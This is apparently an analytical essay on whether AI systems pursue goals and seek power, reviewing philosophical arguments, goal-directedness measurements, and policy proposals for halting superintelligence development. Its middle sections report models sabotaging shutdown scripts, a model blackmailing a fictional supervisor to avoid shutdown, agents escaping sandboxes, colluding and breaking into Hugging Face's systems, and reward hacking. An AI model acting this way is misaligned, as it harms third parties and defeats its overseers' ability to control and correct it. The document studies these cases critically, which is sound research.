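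A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and that receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose a company asks one to move its records to a new database and leaves it to work for three days. When one method fails, the agent tries another, and the easiest way to predict its behavior is to assume that it wants to finish the job. But the company's instruction may stay in the agent's input at every step, so the agent could be responding repeatedly to a written reminder. That kind of goal might disappear when someone deletes the instruction, whereas a goal that training had built into the model might remain.

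### The coherence argument

Some writers have tried to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed in the maximising sense, whatever its design. Their argument generalises Omohundro's example of the agent that drives in circles between three cities. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument from the work of Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

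Expected utility works like the expected winnings of a bet. If a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3 on average. The theory replaces money with utilities, and the known odds with the agent's own degrees of belief:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Here a is an action, Cr(s) is how strongly the agent believes that the world is in state s, U is the utility of the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the states. Mathematicians have proved that an agent will act as though it maximised this sum if its preferences meet four conditions:

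- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

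Bales rejects all three premises that the coherence argument adds. The first is that an agent that breaks any of the conditions will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way, because people will work hard and compete to make it competent. The third is that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

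His objection to the first concerns continuity. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates this condition. The nearest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of something terrible, and still pay it if the risk were one in a billion. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny. Defenders can answer this fairly easily by using a theory without continuity or by keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption.

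The second premise faces stronger objections. Bales points out that company boards often vote by majority. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets. Inconsistent preferences do harm only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. A swindler who cannot exploit them can still lie or make threats, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

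Consistency also has drawbacks. Maximising expected utility across a detailed picture of the world takes more computation than any real system can manage, and the effort developers put into making a system consistent could go towards teaching it something more useful. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts that pressure for competence may bring AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk.

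One objection to the third premise is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a man with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. He ends up where he started but three pence poorer, yet he could still be maximising his utility if he likes bananas best at one o'clock, carrots best at two and apples best at three. An observer can find a utility function to fit any agent, or even a stone, by assigning a positive utility to whatever it actually does and zero to everything else. So knowing only that an AI will maximise expected utility doesn't help anyone predict how it will behave.

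Defenders can make the claim informative by limiting which utility functions count. They might argue that advanced systems will have fairly simple ones, or study what kinds of goals current training methods produce. Bales thinks such approaches could work. But they require some knowledge of an advanced AI's goals, and the coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to predict behaviour without any. If the utility function can depend on the system's own conduct, as Gallow allowed for Sia, a system could maximise expected utility by keeping its promises and never seek power.

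Other defences weaken the conclusion. Bales cites Yudkowsky for a version in which an AI might look like a maximiser in most of its dealings with people, because it would be immune to any trick they could play on it. This avoids the complaint that perfect consistency requires too many resources, but it still leaves open what the AI would want. Defenders can also argue that systems which choose actions for their results will outperform systems that do not, so somebody will build them. This may well be true, but it is a forecast about engineering and competition, much like Carlsmith's case for expecting planners, and no theorem about trades supports it.

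### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) find an ambiguity elsewhere in the case for AI risk. They set out the standard argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

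Müller and Cannon object that the first premise concerns general intelligence, which includes every important kind of human thought, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. A machine with superhuman general intelligence would also be better than people at ethics. It could presumably see that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips, and it would change its goal. They also consider using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises, and tentatively conclude that the argument fails with either meaning.

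Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it working out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never realise that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, or that it ought to reflect on its goal.

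Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. In his view, a machine whose only goal is to win at Go can consider the thought that killing people is bad. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, the thought is false, and an intelligent machine can reject it. If "bad" means contrary to the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and still carry on, because its goal is only to win at Go.

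Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser reflecting on its goal in the same way and considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Like Omohundro's agent, it would judge the change by its current goal, so it would usually stick to paperclips. It might switch if doing so would lead to more paperclips, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in sight, but offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it took up ecosystem preservation.

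This is a good answer to the charge about "intelligence", but it depends heavily on the word "goal". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, no machine could ever abandon a final goal for a worthier one, since an observer could always redescribe the original goal to include the change. Häggström admits that his answer is a bit circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible. We can't learn from the definition of a goal whether a system trained to do one thing will later do another.

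Häggström also says that for his argument to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to make the agent act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out. Even if they did, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's suggestion that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure.

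He concludes only that the risk is above zero, since the argument might fail. He estimates the risk at around 10 percent over the next hundred years. He cannot derive that figure from the two premises, because the second, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, concerns only what is possible.

### Amodei and Yudkowsky on single goals

In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, reopened the question of what kind of goals the pessimists have in mind. It describes their usual argument, in which developers train a system on many different tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the system acquires a general tendency to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there at humanity's expense.

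Amodei thinks that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his view, the argument rests on an unstated assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", choosing actions purely for their results. He replies that Anthropic's research has found models to be far more psychologically complex. In the first stage of training, they absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

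MIRI called this account of the pessimists' case a common misconception and quoted Yudkowsky's explanation. Both appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Yudkowsky writes that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". In his view, a machine that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would produce the same results as one that wants only paperclips. Writers use one goal because it makes the mechanics easier to explain.

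For example, suppose a machine has enough metal for 1,000 objects. The first paperclip is worth 1 to it, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on, while the first staple is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Each extra object of either kind is worth less than the last, but the value of staples falls much faster. The machine does best by making 981 paperclips and 19 staples, which uses all the metal, because neither goal gives it a reason to leave any for people.

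Yudkowsky is right that adding goals does not make a machine safe if none of them concerns people. But the machine in the calculation still makes 19 staples, so a goal can have some effect even when it receives few resources. If one of the machine's goals were to leave people alive and free, and it gave that goal enough weight, it might protect them with little loss to its other goals. Thorstad's concern for other people similarly keeps him from robbing banks, and a hundred more desires for objects would not replace that concern.

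Yudkowsky's reply addresses only half of Amodei's sentence. Amodei also doubts that models choose their actions purely for their results, and a machine with a hundred goals and a utility function would still choose that way. Suppose a company tells an accountant to cut its tax bill. Whether he has one goal or twenty, if he has learned to do accounts honestly, he may never consider forging a receipt, even if he understands that forgery would save money. Amodei suggests that teaching a model how to do its tasks might produce something like this accountant.

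Mowshowitz argues that power is useful for any goal that does not directly conflict with having it, and that an agent guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it should become more powerful, just as one that reasons only from results would. He expects current models to lose their psychological complexity as they improve, because he sees complexity as a way of coping with limitations. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI will effectively act optimally, as people do when they become very good at something.

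The two sides therefore disagree about whether more capable systems will increasingly choose actions for their results, overriding the habits and scruples they learned in training. Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, which may differ from much more capable ones. Mowshowitz's forecast depends on something like the coherence argument, which is open to Bales's objections. The example of human experts doesn't settle the question either, because a surgeon can become much better at operating without becoming more ruthless.

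Amodei concedes part of the pessimists' case when he writes that models become more coherent over long periods as they grow more capable, because longer tasks require it. But coherence here means persistence, and an employee can stick with a project for a year without being willing to do anything at all to complete it.

In other places they don't address each other's arguments. Amodei argues against the view that training will inevitably produce catastrophic power-seeking, but he doesn't name anyone who holds it. Harlan Stewart, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, complains that leaving them unnamed lets Amodei caricature his critics. Stewart also objects that Amodei reverses the burden of proof, because developers should have to show that their projects will not destroy the world. This second objection is about what to do under uncertainty, so agreeing on how AI systems pursue goals would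 not resolve it.

Pessimists describe their own position in different ways. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* accepts that a superintelligence with a complex utility function would behave monomaniacally, because nearly everything would go to whichever goal was slowest to be satisfied. The commenter objects that Amodei calls this a hidden assumption when it is a carefully argued conclusion. On this view, Amodei describes the pessimists' prediction correctly but overlooks their reasons for it.

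Both sides think advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Amodei finds a more moderate version of the pessimists' case plausible, in which models develop many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it persistent and destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or seek power because it has a power-hungry personality. None of this requires a single goal or a proof that power is useful. Mowshowitz calls this claim extremely modest and obvious, and expects some dangerous misalignment by default. Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

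### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Researchers have begun to test how far language models pursue the goals people give them. An obvious method is to see how often a model succeeds, but a model can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as follows:

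Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and using its full ability would give 18. If the model builds a 17-centimetre tower, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres that its full ability would have added. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if a more capable model would have done better. In principle, a thermostat that always switched at the right temperature would also score 1.

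To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For example, they asked a model to work out the height of a single block and let it take any number of measurements with an instrument that had random errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured every block that carefully. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

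They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even though the main tasks involved at most five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below its estimated ability.

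The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. But the newest model was from February 2025, and the study excluded models trained to reason at length because they often invented the results of their own actions. The study also measured only how hard models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that cut corners might have been following another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks goals its developers did not intend.

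The same behaviour often fits several goals. A robot that walks to the kitchen might want food or might want to get away from the living room. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures have problems when goals are vague or underspecified, or when several agents interact. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

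Researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15. All of the model's moves were optimal on grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6 percent on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

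In another test, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that models do not choose their actions purely by working out what would achieve their goals, but the evidence comes from one fairly small model in a very simple world.

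To look for an internal goal, Arghal and colleagues trained a second network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the first model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the goal an average of less than two steps from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real map, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed one. So the model may often have been moving sensibly toward a goal that its internal map slightly misplaced. Overall, though, the model's moves fit the real map better than they fit the probe's single best guess.

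They also found traces of plans in the model's activity. A decoder given the activity from just after the model had reasoned about the problem predicted the model's next move 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Given the activity from before the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

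A goal in the internal sense must also drive the planning. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. If the model was using the map that the probe had found, it should have changed course. Changing a single layer of the network at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. The model's activity contains information about where the goal is, but Arghal and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

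## Tests and incidents that opposing sides both cite

Arghal and colleagues gave a model a harmless goal in a simple world. The results that people cite in arguments about AI risk come from messier settings, where models have sabotaged their own shutdown, blackmailed a fictional supervisor and broken into another company's computers. Some people attribute these results to instrumental convergence, while others attribute them to conflicting instructions, role-play or habits learned in training.

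### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the most comprehensive study of this kind, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

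Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. If they resisted because being turned off would stop them from finishing the problems, they did so for much the same reason Omohundro's chess robot would. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

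The rival explanation is that the models were told both to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, without a clear indication of which mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a rerun designed to test this. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down.

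| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance, because it includes runs in which Gemini tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the three versions at the bottom of the table, in 500 runs of each.

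If self-preservation explained the resistance, the model should have resisted most when it faced replacement and continued to resist after the maths was finished. If the drive to complete its task explained it, the model should have had no reason to resist in either case once it had been told that shutdown came first. The results fit the second explanation better. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it often treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. This possibility came up in 89 percent of the runs in which it was warned and still failed to comply. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key without ending the game.

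This makes the test weaker evidence for both sides. If Gemini did not believe that anyone would wipe it, its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real threat. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain. Its researchers also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, so small changes in wording had a large effect.

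Commenters on the post agreed about the numbers but interpreted them differently. One argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, even without a lasting wish to survive. Another called this "narrow" instrumental convergence and distinguished it from a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself in any setting. They found the narrow kind much less worrying because someone who can set a model's goal in plain words can also tell it that shutdown always comes first. The first commenter replied that models would rediscover the same harmful means across tasks, and that nobody can prohibit all of them in advance.

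A third commenter proposed an experiment that could separate the narrow kind from the general kind. Researchers would give the model a goal through training instead of instructions, then ask it to shut down without giving it a competing task. Resistance would show that the model still pursued its trained goal when nobody had asked it to. A Google DeepMind researcher expected stronger resistance in such a test.

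### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment (harmful choices that models make while acting as agents) caused a stir because one of Anthropic's models attempted blackmail. In Thorstad's description, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

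Blackmail is a more alarming way to avoid shutdown than tampering with a script, because it requires exploiting another person's weakness. Conflicting instructions may not explain it, either. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post cited Anthropic's study as apparent evidence that models resist shutdown even without being given a specific goal.

The best-known critique is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that Anthropic's own supplementary material acknowledges how far the scenario encouraged blackmail. The scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal. They conclude that the study shows models can produce such behaviour, but reveals little about how often they would in ordinary work. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't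 show what he wants or how he behaves offstage.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, is repeating the mistakes of ape language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught sign language to chimpanzees and were thrilled when one, Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Hardly anyone counted how often the animals produced meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, and he recorded every exchange. Nim's longest string of signs, 16 in all, was begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

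Anecdotes about AI can grow more impressive in the same way as they are retold. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to keep out machines. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, because the model could not. They also object to studies without proper controls. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two, which will sound sinister when reported. But a model might waver in the same way over a harmless conflict, such as being told to recommend one dessert while having information that another is better.

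They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future. Their objection also weakens claims about frequency more than claims about possibility. A single unprompted act of blackmail shows that safety training had not ruled it out, even if the researchers tried hard to produce it. To find out whether pressure explains the result, researchers could keep the emails but give the model an easy, honest way to prevent the shutdown. They could also replace the shutdown with a decision that doesn't affect the model. If the model stopped blackmailing once it had the honest option, that would suggest it had lacked alternatives. It would be better evidence of a drive to survive if the blackmail continued and happened far more often when the model itself was at stake.

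### Reinforcement learning and the OLMo-3 checkpoints

The shutdown and blackmail tests examine finished models, so they cannot show where the behaviour came from. A plausible cause is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If pursuing goals leads systems to seek power, one might expect this training to make them seek more of it.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on 16 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, which are copies its developers released from different points in its training. The model first learned from example answers, then learned to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and finally underwent reinforcement learning with rewards for results a program could verify, such as correct maths solutions. Each checkpoint attempted the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval,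 a benchmark covering evasion of shutdown, hacking, self-copying, concealment of unwanted behaviour, strategic appearance of alignment, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer between 0 and 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

After learning from examples, the model showed such behaviour on 19 tasks (25.0 percent). This rose to 29 (38.2 percent) after training on preferences and 35 (46.1 percent) at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but the final model showed it on only 9 (11.8 percent). The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, although Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last checkpoints.

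Someone could report that further training nearly doubled the rate of power-seeking behaviour by stopping at step 200, or that it more than halved the rate by comparing only the first and last checkpoints. The evidence for the fall is stronger. For the smaller model, the paper gives a p-value of 0.015 in its abstract and 0.009 in its body for the same test, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. The early rise during reinforcement learning could be partly noise. At step 175 the rate was 34.2 percent, lower than before reinforcement learning began. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also agreed on only 55 percent of answers at step 200, compared with 88 percent at the end.

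The results count against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. But a defender of instrumental convergence can reply that resources and survival are of little use for solving a maths problem that takes a few minutes, so the training did little to reinforce seeking them. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point about narrow rewards. They also caution that the final model might have become less likely to express power-seeking reasoning without losing whatever produced it. They also limited the length of every answer, so if the model learned to reason at greater length, it may sometimes have reached the limit before forming a plan.

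The benchmark itself is open to the complaint about role-play. One task puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. It asks the model to describe its plans, including steps that people might not immediately notice, and to say whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model could earn a high score just by answering the question. Tests that let models act, instead of describing what they would do, would provide stronger evidence. So would comparing models trained on short problems with models trained on long projects in which extra resources help. The instrumental reading would gain support if power-seeking rose only in the models trained on long projects and continued in unrelated tasks afterwards.

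### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. Many found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

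At first, the agents seemed to be trying to steal answers that would let them pass. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for those answers. Three investigators, two of them from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

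The agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but after reading the paper describing the benchmark, they concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check the agents' methods, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

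Supporters of the instrumental reading can point out that many agents with different tasks sought the same means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began seeking access, credentials and information that might help the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that starts with control of the AI company. She expects agents to be able to run a lasting covert operation inside such a company within another six months, though she presents this as her personal view.

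The agents' behaviour does not fit every item on Bostrom's list, because they were not protecting themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results, and several ended their own runs early. They may have been serving a shared goal.

ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, passes on a more reassuring description, that the models were misaligned in their means but not their ends. They took forbidden routes, but wanted only to achieve the task they had been given. The same article cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argues that reward hacking, or earning a high score in an unintended way, does not imply the more dangerous properties of instrumental convergence. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, denies that any agent went rogue. He argues that ExploitGym is meant to test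 hacking and blames OpenAI's sloppiness.

OpenAI's account better supports an explanation based on training and circumstances. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating, which further training reinforced. In a test designed after the incident, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public version of ChatGPT.

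That follow-up shows that the setting matters a great deal, but not that instrumental convergence was absent. Taking credentials because they might help to pass a test is a harmful use of means, and the pursuit claim is about means. Bradley's objection counts against the reading that the agents wanted power in every setting, or enough of it to disempower humanity, but not against the claim that capable agents will pursue whatever helps with their current task. Newport's account also omits that many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused for that reason, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

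Others rejected the story altogether. Häggström says in *Going rogue* that several correspondents, including an academic computer scientist, argued that it was a fake publicity stunt. This is very hard to believe, because independent investigators examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. However, they relied heavily on AI to analyse the records and could not question the main model.

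Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded two questions that bear directly on the dispute, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. One useful experiment would be to tell similar agents truthfully that only the flag counts, and give them a way to report a broken task. If they handed in the flag or stopped, their aim was probably the score. If they kept gathering access after passing, the single task would no longer be enough to explain their behaviour.

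### What the evidence would have to show

Thorstad sets out the argument from such results to catastrophe in three steps. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will therefore probably resist it too. The third is that some of those future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He expects critics to accept the first two steps and dispute the third.

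He gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' study doesn't establish the third step. The maths test involved no serious harm, and the evidence comes from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived the instruction to comply came from Grok 4, so the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. And Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance in the three models it tested. The Hugging Face incident weakens the first objection, because the agents damaged a real company's security. But agents that will break into a company to pass a test might still stop short of causing mass death.

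Evidence from harmless tasks may be a poor guide to how agents would act in catastrophic cases, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the things an agent might care about. Thorstad makes this point against the theoretical argument that agents will resist shutdown because survival is useful. Defenders of that argument could extend it to catastrophic cases by assuming that agents don't value human welfare for its own sake, or that their other goals can often outweigh a catastrophe, but he considers these strong assumptions that still need support. A system could resist shutdown every time in a maths test without meeting either assumption.

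Formal arguments don't remove the need for this evidence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad answers that an agent can want to carry on and still prefer to stop once someone asks. His example is his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk, wants to eat it, and drops it when asked. Gemini accepted shutdown when its instructions were clear, but Grok 4 often did not, even after Schlatter and colleagues had told it to accept shutdown at the expense of its task.

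A test of the third step would therefore need to vary the stakes as well as the instructions. Researchers could give models clear orders to stop, explain why, and steadily increase the stated harm from carrying on. If models that resisted at low stakes stopped resisting as the harm grew, the results would count against the catastrophe claim. If they resisted just as much, the results would support one of Thorstad's two assumptions. The models would also have to believe the scenario, and Gemini's suspicions about the maths test suggest that this would be difficult to arrange.

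## Opposed policies from the strong reading: halt, build first, deter rivals

People who accept the strong reading believe that superintelligence would by default take power from humanity and keep it. The policy they support still depends on who else they think might build it, whether they expect rival governments to keep an agreement, and whether they think anyone could make it safe in time. Some want to halt development everywhere, others want a careful developer to build it first, and others want states to deter each other from building it.

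### Halting development everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the danger bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to prevent this. Their case for it runs as follows:

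1. A superintelligence that nobody had aligned could permanently disempower humanity, and would plausibly cause its extinction.
2. Developers are not on course to solve alignment before somebody builds one.
3. People would get no second attempt.
4. A superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a halt has to cover every country.
5. The United States and China could lead such a halt and check that the other was complying.

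Someone who accepts the strong reading and is pessimistic about alignment research will probably accept the first four steps. Step 5 is a bridging premise about governments.

The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Requires approval and monitoring |
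| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new run of that size would be illegal, though people could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

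The treaty would also prohibit some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run of just under 10²² operations could match one of today's 10²⁴ runs in a little over four years, without needing permission. If a country broke the treaty or stayed outside it, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success.

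*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises the serious objection that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper is criticizing a voluntary moratorium with no means of verification, whereas Scher and colleagues propose inspections backed by force. But the objection still applies to getting the two governments to sign. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough at present, and answer that leaders who understood the danger would agree. A person can accept everything MIRI claims about machines and still doubt this forecast about leaders.

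Another objection is that such a treaty would help authoritarian governments by centralising computing and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is aimed at people who think a company could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts.

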